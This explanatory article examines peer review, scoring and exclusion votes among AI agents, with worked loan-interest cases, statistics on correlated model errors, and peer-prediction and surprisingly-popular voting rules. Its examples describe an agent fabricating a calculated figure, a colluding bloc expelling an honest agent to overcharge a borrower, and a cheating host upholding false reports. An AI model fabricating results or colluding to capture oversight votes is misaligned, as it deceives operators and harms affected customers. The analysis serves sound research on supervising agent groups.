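# Peer review and peer voting among AI agents: when removing dissenters entrenches the majority's errors

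## How AI agents review, vote on and remove one another

Peer voting is a way to supervise a group of AI agents by having them judge one another. An agent is an AI model set up to act over several steps, using tools or exchanging messages with other agents. Today the model is usually a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the agent as software scaffolding, such as tools, communication protocols and a memory. Companies end up with groups of agents through ordinary work. For example, an agent that processes new hires has to deal with the agent that sets up their computer access and another that puts them on the payroll.

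A peer vote is a vote by agents on the work, honesty or standing of another agent in the same group. Some groups also use peer votes to exclude agents, which means removing them from the group or cutting their voting weight to zero. These votes protect a group when most voters are honest, competent and independent of one another, but they can remove the members who were right if most voters are lying or wrong in the same way.

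### Why operators let agents judge one another

AI agents review one another's work mainly because there is too much of it for people to check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. Running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws. A security team could check 266 reports by hand, but it could hardly read every step the 45 agents took to produce them.

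In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left groups of ten agents to run a simulated town for 15 days. They argue that if humans review every action, the system can work only as fast as its reviewers, which cancels the time the agents save. They list self-government by the agents as one alternative, and describe all the alternatives as plausible but untested over long periods.

The other reason operators use votes is that they often lack ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the true conduct, established independently of the agents' votes. Ground truth is available for a school arithmetic problem, but usually not for a legal summary or a judgement about whether a colleague's code is safe, at least not by the day somebody has to act. Operators therefore tend to rely on votes in the cases where the results are hardest to check.

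### Choosing, scoring and excluding

Agents vote for three purposes, and the purposes carry very different risks.

In one form of peer review, several agents propose solutions, criticise each other's and choose one as the answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) deals with groups of this kind in which some members are "Byzantine", a computing term for a component that may fail in any way, including by lying. An agent in such a group cannot tell on its own which of the messages it receives to trust. Some systems split the roles. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design in which workers propose answers and a majority of evaluators must accept them.

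Agents also score each other's work. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of answers to the same question, including its own. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents graded one another on two standard tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. Both tests have answer keys, so the grades could be compared with real accuracy, and they aligned strongly with it. But the grades also shifted with visible identity, the order of presentation and the judge's severity.

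In some multi-agent systems, agents can vote to remove one another. In Emergence World, an agent at the town hall can draft a proposal, even one to delete another agent, and it takes effect if 70% of the vote is in favour. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a group of nine named a peer to remove, and six votes were initially enough to remove one. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that depend on a shared lake vote on whether to exile a member.

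Exclusion differs from choosing and scoring because it changes who votes on later questions. When a group only picks a wrong answer, the same voters get the next question and may do better. Suppose six of nine agents are wrong about something, and the group expels one of the three that are right. The six then hold 75% of the votes instead of 67%, and only two agents are left to object. Excluding an agent that was honest and right is a wrongful removal.

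The border between scoring and excluding is blurry, because many schemes turn scores into voting weight. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, and gives each agent a local reputation

r = α / (α + β),

where α counts good outcomes, β counts bad ones, and both start at 1. A vote on the winning side adds one to α. A vote on the losing side adds one to β. A new agent thus starts at 1/2, and a single vote moves it to 2/3 or to 1/3 depending on whether it sided with the result. Whether it was correct doesn't enter into the update. Johnson softens this with a minimum weight that no agent can fall below, and with a bonus for an agent whose challenge leads to the retraction of an accepted entry. Without the minimum, an agent that the others kept outvoting would drift towards exclusion without anyone having proposed it.

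### A generic procedure

Designs differ, and plenty of them skip steps. Johnson's is among the fuller ones: agents vote on entries in the knowledge base, and a separate ladder of sanctions applies to the agents themselves. Put together with features of other systems, it gives a generic procedure for removing an agent:

1. An agent files a complaint that names another agent and what it did. Some such trigger keeps the workload down. In Johnson's protocol a new entry simply stands unless somebody objects within a set time, for instance three hours.
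2. The complainant attaches evidence, such as logs, files or a fresh calculation. Somebody has to check that the evidence exists. In three sample records from *EIO-Agents* (2026), a system for evaluating agents, 70 decisions by a jury of AI models rested only on a juror's quotation that appeared in no source. The system threw them out.
3. The group forms a jury, the subset of agents that decides one case. A sensible rule keeps the accuser and the accused off it.
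4. The jurors cast their ballots. Johnson wants the ballots sealed until voting closes, so that no juror can copy another, and asks for a stated reason with each.
5. A fixed rule compares the count with a threshold, the share of votes needed for a decision, such as one half or two thirds.
6. Software applies the sanction, which may be a warning, a limit on activity, a suspension or a ban. It has to be software, Johnson points out, because many agents keep no memory between sessions, and an agent under sanction may know nothing about it the next time it runs.
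7. The accused agent can appeal. Johnson sends disputed entries to a fresh panel that leaves out the original reviewers, and cases that remain contested after arbitration to a human.

Johnson tested parts of this protocol in a simulation with 100 simple software agents, but the simulation never used the sanctions, so how well the ladder works is unknown.

An appeal can also show that a rule is at fault, rather than either side. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical dispute over a compliance agent that flagged an order because of an old news record. The stored trace of the agent's reasoning shows that it applied the written rule correctly, so the remedy is to amend the rule.

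### Nine agents and one false result

Suppose nine agents, numbered 1 to 9, work for a lender. They have to compute the interest on a loan of $1,000,000 at 6% a year, from 1 January to 1 March 2027. Under the contract, interest runs on the actual number of days, which is 59, over a year of 360 days:

1,000,000 × 0.06 × 59/360 = $9,833.33.

Eight of the agents get this figure. Agent 9 skips the calculation, makes up $9,500 and reports it as computed.

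Agent 4 notices and files a complaint, attaching its own working and agent 9's activity log, which contains no calculation. Neither agent 4 nor agent 9 votes, so the other seven agents form the jury. Each juror redoes the sum, gets $9,833.33 and casts a sealed vote for removal. Removal requires two thirds of the jury, or at least five votes, and all seven jurors vote for it. The software then cuts off agent 9's access.

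Agent 9 may appeal once. A group of nine is too small for Johnson's fresh panel, because seven agents have already sat and the other two are parties to the case. The same seven therefore hear the appeal. Agent 9 has no new evidence, and they uphold its removal. No person had to read anything for the group to remove a member that invents figures.

### The same nine with a shared mistake

Now suppose that agents 1 to 6 run on one model, which tends to count every month as 30 days. Some financial contracts use that convention, but this one doesn't. The six agents count 60 days and get $10,000. Agents 7, 8 and 9 read the contract correctly and get $9,833.33, and agent 9 reports that figure.

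Agent 4 sees that agent 9's number differs from its own and, in good faith, files a complaint about a false result. It attaches its own calculation, which is neatly laid out but wrong. Agent 9's log does contain a calculation this time, but the number of days looks wrong to agent 4. The jury is again everyone except the two parties: agents 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, who share agent 4's mistake, and agents 7 and 8, who don't. The jurors redo the calculation. Five get $10,000 and vote for removal, and two get $9,833.33 and vote against. Removal takes five votes, so agent 9 is removed.

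Agent 9 might survive on appeal by pointing to the clause about actual days. If this persuades even one of the five, the count falls to four against three and the removal fails. But if the shared error lies in how the model reads that clause, the five will misread it again.

Every step ran as designed, but the group wrongly removed an agent because this time the voters' errors were correlated. Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents make on the same questions because they share data, design or influences. The five jurors form a bloc, a set of agents that vote together, by agreement or because they share an error. A group is in a state of capture when a dishonest or mistaken bloc decides the outcome of its votes.

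### Dishonest majorities and mistaken ones

The same five-to-two vote could also result from collusion. Suppose agents 1 to 6 understand the contract and have agreed to overcharge the borrower by $166.67. They remove agent 9 because it reports the correct figure. The ballots, count and verdict are the same as in the honest mistake, so an auditor who looks only at the tally cannot tell collusion from error.

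The remedy depends on whether a juror is mistaken or dishonest. A mistaken juror may change its vote when it sees better evidence, whereas a dishonest one already has the evidence and is voting against it. Using jurors built on different models is a good defence against a shared misreading, but a weaker one against a group planted to vote together.

Much of the writing on the subject relies on an "honest majority", but an honest majority can still be wrong. Johnson assumes that the votes of honest agents outweigh all the others, and defines an honest agent as one that votes according to its genuine assessment. Agents 1 to 6, with their 30-day months, meet that definition, so the assumption holds and the group still expels a correct member. Johnson recognises this gap, warning that agents on the same model are not independent judges and that a check on conduct cannot catch a false claim made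 in good faith.

Such shared habits show up readily in experiments. When Anthropic had 30 agents running on the same model start building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branch. That did no harm in itself, but agents can repeat a bad decision in the same way. They can also pass errors to one another. *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a short report from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, describes a successor to Emergence World in which agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number. The report does not specify whether that agent had done anything wrong.

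The clearest numbers on dishonesty come from *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). The paper divided the agents of a simulated town among three organisations and let one organisation run the central host that ruled on whether a reported crime was proven. When the host cheated, it upheld none of the 42 complaints against that organisation's agents and all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents. All the agents ran on a single model, Grok, which the researchers picked as a worst case, so their behaviour may not carry over to other models. But the cheating organisation needed no majority because it controlled the evidence step, and that point about the procedure does apply to other models.

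### The choices that decide the outcome

Small changes to the loan case would have prevented agent 9's removal. The first is a change to who votes. If one of the five mistaken jurors had run on a model that reads the contract correctly, the count would have been four to three, one vote short of removal.

Showing the jurors one another's votes could have made things worse. If agents 7 and 8 had seen five votes for removal before casting their own, they might have switched. This would have been conformity, which is when an agent changes its answer or vote because others hold a different one, without new evidence. The vote would then have been seven to nil, the same count as in the conviction of the agent with the invented figure, and the record would have shown no disagreement.

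A designer also chooses the jury and the number of votes needed to remove an agent. If removal takes six votes instead of five, agent 9 stays and the fabricator is still removed, but two accomplices on the jury could then protect a liar instead of three. Over a longer run, the results also depend on how each removal changes the next jury, and on whether agents report offences and apply the rules evenly.

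The remaining choice is which outside check to use. An outside check is evidence about who is right that does not come from the voting agents. In the loan case, it could be a person who reads the contract or an interest calculator already tested against it. *EIO-Agents* builds the need for an outside check into its labels. In its record of an agent that handles healthcare operations, 30 of the 34 findings came from the jury. The system marked none of the 34 as proven and recommended that a human review the evidence instead of blocking the agent.

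## What votes alone can show when there is no answer key

When eight agents out of nine agree, the natural guess is that the ninth is faulty. Peer exclusion depends on that guess, and under the right conditions it is a very good one. Suppose that each agent gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, that their mistakes are independent, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If eight vote yes and one votes no, the odds that yes is correct are

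(0.8 / 0.2)^(8 − 1) = 4^7 = 16,384 to 1.

But if each agent is right only 20% of the time, the same formula gives odds of 16,384 to 1 in favour of the lone dissenter, and at 50% the vote carries no information. The tally is eight to one in every case, so an operator has to know how accurate the voters are to interpret it. Without an answer key, the only evidence of their accuracy is more votes.

### The mirror image

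Collecting more votes doesn't show which answers are correct. The table below gives five agents' votes on five questions, with two possible answer keys. Key B reverses every answer in key A.

| Question | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
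| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Right under key A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | | |
| Right under key B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | | |

Key A matches the majority on every question. If it is the true key, agent 5 is incompetent and the group should remove it. If key B is true, agent 5 is the only competent member, and removing it would be wrongful.

The comparison starts with key A, assuming that agents 1 to 4 are right 80% of the time and agent 5 is right 20% of the time. Agent 1 got four questions right and one wrong, which has probability 0.8^4 × 0.2 = 0.08192. Agent 5 got four wrong, each with probability 0.8, and one right, with probability 0.2, so its column also has probability 0.08192. The whole table has probability 0.08192^5, or about 3.7 in a million.

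For key B, we swap the accuracies, so that agents 1 to 4 are right 20% of the time and agent 5 is right 80% of the time. Agent 1 has four wrong answers, each with probability 0.8, and one right answer, with probability 0.2. Its column again has probability 0.08192, and so does every other column. The votes are therefore equally likely under keys A and B.

The two explanations fit the votes equally well for any number of agents and questions. Reversing the key turns each right answer into a wrong one, but replacing each agent's accuracy p with 1 − p gives that answer the same probability as before.

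An operator can break the tie with outside knowledge. For example, if the operator knows that three of the five true answers must be yes, key A fits and key B doesn't. The operator can also reasonably believe that agents of a certain kind are usually competent, but that belief has to come from something other than these votes.

Agreement is slightly better evidence of a correct answer when a question has more than two possible answers, because agents that err independently tend to give different wrong answers. That advantage disappears when they share one particular wrong answer, such as the $10,000 that six agents computed in the loan case.

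All the language models in a group are sometimes wrong more often than they are right. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each model was right between 10% and 28% of the time, so reversing every answer would have been far more accurate. On 100 ordinary factual questions from another test, the same models were right 61% to 80% of the time. The exam sample is small, and its questions are unusually hard because the exam's compilers screened out those that leading models could already answer. Newer models would also do better on it.

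### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to use medical records to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true answer is unknown. The model later became a standard tool for combining the judgements of paid online workers. Its key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that the voters' responses are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.

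A simple version, with one accuracy for each agent, shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Let p_i be agent i's accuracy, and let c_i = 2p_i − 1 be its edge over guessing. The edge is 1 for an agent that is always right, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for an agent that is always wrong. Two agents agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j),

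which rearranges to 2a_ij − 1 = c_i c_j. With three agents there are three such equations, and they give

c_1² = (2a_12 − 1)(2a_13 − 1) / (2a_23 − 1).

Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, agents 1 and 3 on 66%, and agents 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so agent 1's edge is 0.8 or −0.8, and its accuracy is 90% or 10%. The accuracies of agents 2 and 3 are correspondingly 80% and 70%, or 20% and 30%. All three edges must have the same sign because each pair agrees more than half the time. The agreement rates therefore leave two possible sets of accuracies, but they don't show whether the agents are usually right or usually wrong, which is what an operator most needs to know.

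*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) discusses an earlier formula with the same plus-or-minus sign and shows a way to detect when it fails. Every actual score on a finite test is a fraction, so an irrational square root means the formula's assumptions don't hold for that test.

Software usually fits the model by taking the majority's answers as a provisional key, grading each agent against them, giving the better agents more weight, working out a new key, and repeating until nothing changes. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes the majority vote as the natural and common place to start. On the table above, the procedure starts at key A and stays there, but it would also have stayed at key B if it had started there. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) uses a starting point that encodes the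 belief that most annotators are consistent, partly to avoid this kind of switch. That is a sensible choice for paid annotators, but it assumes an answer to the question that an auditor of a possibly captured group is trying to settle.

*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three assumptions that researchers typically use to choose between the solutions. They may assume that every worker is right at least half the time, that the workers' average accuracy is at least half, or that worker number 1 is right at least half the time. The last is by far the easiest to check. If an operator has tested agent 5 separately and found it better than chance, key B follows and the other four agents are the inaccurate ones.

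None of this helps when the voters' errors are correlated. If three agents always give the same answer because they share a model, their agreement rates are all 100%, and the formula gives each an accuracy of 100% (or 0%), regardless of how often they are right.

Votes can prove a few things without any assumption about the voters. If two agents disagree on 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one of them made 20 or more mistakes. If the job requires 90% accuracy, the operator knows that at least one agent falls short, but not which. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning to language models that act as judges, by finding every set of scores that is logically consistent with their answers, including sets with correlated errors. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) concludes that only an answer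 key, or an outside signal that the operator treats as authoritative, can show that a consistent set of scores is also correct.

### A short list instead of a verdict

An operator who can't tell which of two answer keys is right can keep both. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied data in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine and the rest may be anything, including points chosen by an adversary. At α = 1/2 they found the same symmetry as in the voting table. The fake half may be a shifted copy of the genuine half, and then no method can tell which is which.

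An algorithm can often return a short list of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. In this approach, called "list-decodable" learning, the list has at most m answers, and at least one lies within an error ε of the truth.

For votes, counting shows why the list is short. If at least a third of nine agents are right, the correct answer has at least three votes, and at most three answers can have that many. In the loan case only two do: $10,000, with six votes, and $9,833.33, with three. For data that vary from point to point, Charikar and colleagues reason that false points close to the genuine ones can do little harm, while those far away form a separate cluster and get their own entry on the list. The guarantee weakens as the genuine share, α, falls. In estimating an average, the error grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so cutting the genuine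 share from a quarter to a sixteenth about doubles the error.

A little trusted data is then enough to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified points. In the voting table, one question is enough because keys A and B differ on every question. If a person establishes that the answer to question 1 is no, key A is ruled out. Real lists are less clear-cut, so an audit will usually need more than one question.

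Trusted data can be used to select an answer from a list of candidates, but not to make that answer more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answer chosen from them was also inaccurate.

This is a reason for a group that votes on exclusion to put off removals until after the check. While agents 7, 8 and 9 are in the group, $9,833.33 is on the list. If the group has already expelled them, an auditor can still find out that $10,000 is wrong, but no remaining agent offers the right figure.

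### Paying agents to report honestly

So far the votes have been answers alone. Economists have tried to learn more from voters by rewarding them according to how their reports relate to other people's. The basic rule, peer prediction, comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) and was meant for people rating products whose true quality will never be announced.

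Paying raters to match one another doesn't work. A rater who has a bad experience with a well-regarded product still expects the next person to have a good one, so she would report a good experience to collect the reward. Miller and colleagues instead convert each report into a forecast of another rater's report, and pay for the quality of the forecast. In one version, rater i's score is

ln g(a_j | a_i),

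where a_i is her report, a_j is the other rater's report, and g is the probability of the second given the first.

In their example, half of all products are of high quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85% of the time and a low-quality one 45% of the time. From these figures, a rater who had a good experience should put the chance that the next rater has one too at 71%. A rater who had a bad experience should put it at 54%. If she honestly reports the bad experience, her expected score is

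0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If she claims a good one, the rule scores her on a forecast of 71%, which she has reason to think too high:

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

So she does better by reporting honestly, even though she still expects the next report to disagree with hers. Among agents that review one another's code, a rule like this would reward an agent for reporting a flaw that most reviewers would miss.

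The example depends on everyone sharing the same starting probabilities, the operator knowing them, and the other raters being honest. If all the raters instead report a good experience whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while a group of honest raters averages −0.63. A rater in the dishonest group who truthfully reported a bad experience would score ln 0.54 = −0.62. The rule therefore gives the group a higher score for uninformative reports and penalises a member for telling the truth.

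Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a later version of peer prediction to language models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then with it. The second participant's score is the improvement:

log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t),

where A_s is the answer being scored and A_t the one being predicted. An answer that the expert could have predicted anyway earns little.

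The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to undo the damage using these scores as the reward. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. To explain why weak experts work, the researchers compare them to a juror who can't solve the case alone and relies heavily on what an informant provides, so a misleading informant does visible damage.

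But the method needs an honest majority, or something close to one. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better. A much smaller expert still favoured honesty at two against two, and gave mixed results at three deceptive participants to one. This is consistent with the mirror-image result because the expert had more than yes-or-no votes to go on: the participants wrote out their reasoning at length, and it had some knowledge of its own. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem, since their theorems cover only agents that deceive independently. Scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but fell with it in general knowledge (−0.56).

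### The surprisingly popular answer

Peer prediction is designed to elicit honest votes, but most honest voters can still be wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the "surprisingly popular" rule for finding the correct answer in such cases. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how the others will vote. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted on average.

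The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the big city they have heard of, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to say yes. Both groups therefore predict a higher share of yes votes than there actually is. The correct answer, "no", is "surprisingly popular" because it gets more votes than people predicted.

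Prelec and colleagues also showed why asking voters how confident they are isn't enough. They set up idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and of a second one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), with voters who reason perfectly from what they know:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
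| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidences are identical, so any rule that uses only those must get one of the two questions wrong. The predictions differ because they draw on what voters know about how the vote would go if the correct answer were different. About 95% would have voted yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and only 17% would have voted yes if Columbia were not.

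When people voted, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 48% fewer on the state capital questions alone.

The rule works only if the minority knows the truth and also knows that the others don't. In the loan case, suppose the six mistaken agents predict that 90% of the group will answer $10,000, and the three correct agents, aware of the common mistake, predict 60%. The average prediction is (6 × 90 + 3 × 60)/9 = 80%. Only 67% give that answer, so the rule picks $9,833.33. But if the three correct agents assume that everybody reads the contract properly and predict 10%, the average falls to 63%. The actual 67% is now higher than predicted, so the rule picks the wrong answer, $10,000.

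A bloc can also cheat by misreporting its predictions. If the six claim to expect only 50% support for their own answer while the three predict 60%, the average prediction is 53% and $10,000 wins again. Prelec and colleagues foresaw this kind of manipulation and suggest discouraging it with the Bayesian truth serum, an earlier scheme of Prelec's that pays voters for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out more common than predicted. That might deter a voter who wants the payment, but it is a weaker deterrent for a bloc that cares more about who gets removed.

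The truth serum can still help draw out what a model already believes. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used it as a training reward by treating several answers from one model to the same question as votes. After training without an answer key, the model switched its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. However, they state that the votes in their setup reflect the model's own belief and not the correct answer, so a model that counts every month as 30 days would be rewarded for sticking to $10,000.

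### Tests of the surprisingly popular rule on language models

Language models have mostly failed to reproduce the human results. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They prove that if agents err independently and do at least as well as guessing, the correct answer has a bigger average lead under majority voting than under the surprisingly popular rule. They calculated the agents' predictions of each other's answers from how often those answers coincide, rather than asking for them. In a simulation with four agents of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy, majority voting got 85% of yes-or-no questions right and the surprisingly popular rule got 80%.

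Ai and colleagues then tried an "inverse" version of the rule, which compares the votes with the predictions that would follow if the agents had given the opposite answers. It got 90% right, about the same as the best single agent. To see where the gain comes from, suppose two agents are always right and two guess. When the vote splits two against two, a majority rule has to pick at random, but the inverse rule picks the answer of the pair that always agree with each other. Here too, if that pair were always wrong instead, the record of votes would look the same and the inverse rule would be wrong every time. Ai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no agent does worse than chance.

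The gains on real models were small. When four models answered a multiple-choice exam, majority voting scored 89.3%, the inverse rule 90.0%, and a related method that weights agents by their estimated accuracy 90.4%. The questions on which at least two of the models chose the same wrong option are more informative about peer voting. On those questions, majority voting scored 17%, the inverse rule 19%, and the weighted method 25%. Low scores are expected on questions picked for shared mistakes, but even the weighted method got three quarters of them wrong.

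Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did ask models to predict what percentage of language models would answer yes. They collected 25 answers from each of five models and found no consistent gain from the surprisingly popular rule across four tests. On the 35 hard exam questions, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, but this didn't hold on the other tests, so an operator couldn't simply reverse the rule. The models were much better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying correct ones. The rule needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that it will be outvoted, and the models rarely produced one.

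In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu ran the test closest to actual peer review, in which four language models judged 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and every variant of the truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. But the truth-serum variants better indicated how far to trust each result, with a calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) 21% to 32% lower. Liu recommends them for estimating uncertainty, not for replacing the vote.

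That suggests using these methods more modestly, to choose what to check. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats agreement among models as a possible warning sign that a question should be checked with evidence, a tool or a human. In a vote on exclusion, if the agents all predict an easy conviction, an operator could send the case to an auditor before the software cuts off anyone's access.

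## Choosing voters that do not make the same mistakes

The usual argument for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarises it as follows: if each voter is better than chance and votes independently, a larger panel is more accurate, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. For a yes-or-no question and an odd number n of voters, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

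Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2.

Here k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

In the last column, voters are worse than chance, so the theorem works in reverse. Each extra pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a very large group is almost certain to be wrong.

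Both columns assume that agents make errors independently. Agents that share a model, training data or sources don't, and this matters far more when removing agents than when picking answers.

### Questions that fool almost everyone

Suppose nine agents answer yes-or-no questions. On 90% of the questions, each agent is right with probability 0.8. The other 10% are traps, such as a question about a contract that counts days in an unusual way, and on these each agent is right with probability 0.1. The agents err independently within each kind of question. Each agent's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

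Now eight agents give one answer and the ninth gives the other. Usually this is an ordinary question on which one agent slipped:

0.9 × (9 × 0.8^8 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But it may be a trap that one agent escaped:

0.1 × (9 × 0.1 × 0.9^8) = 0.039.

The remaining possibilities, such as eight agents all getting an ordinary question wrong, add less than 0.0001. The chance that the lone dissenter is right is therefore 0.039 / (0.272 + 0.039) = 0.125, or one in eight.

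An operator who knew only the average accuracy and assumed independence would calculate the odds in favour of the majority as (0.73/0.27)^7, or about 1,056 to 1. That operator would expect to remove a correct agent in about one of every thousand removals, but would actually do so in about 125.

The same calculation for the other splits gives an odder result:

| Split | Majority wrong, independent voters at 73% | Majority wrong, with trap questions |
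|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 27% | 21% |
| 6 to 3 | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 0.09% | 12% |
| 9 to 0 | 0.01% | 24% |

With trap questions, a majority of six is the most reliable, and a unanimous vote is wrong nearly a quarter of the time. Agents that are right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently should disagree fairly often, so complete agreement is partly a sign that they have all made the same mistake. Requiring a near-unanimous vote before removing an agent sounds cautious, but it would select many of the cases where the voters share a mistake.

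An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. The majority is right on 88% of all questions here, against 93% for independent voters.

Removing the dissenter doesn't improve the group in this example, because all nine agents are equally good. It does harm when some agents are better than others. Suppose one of the nine is right 80% of the time on traps too, which makes it the best member. It is then the lone dissenter on 6.5% of questions, compared with 3.1% for each of the others, so a rule that expels lone dissenters is about twice as likely to expel the best agent as any other.

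### How alike the errors of real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

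Models that shared a developer or a base architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. This makes it difficult to choose voters, since the best-qualified agents tend to make the same mistakes.

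Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, each grading the other models against its own answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. In a peer vote on competence, that bias puts the best agent in the group at a disadvantage.

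Kohli converts correlation into a number that is easier to use, the effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

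The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with 0.02% for independent voters. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Their errors were also more correlated than those in the trap example above, where the correlation is only 0.22, though these models are now old.

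Using models from different developers only partly reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

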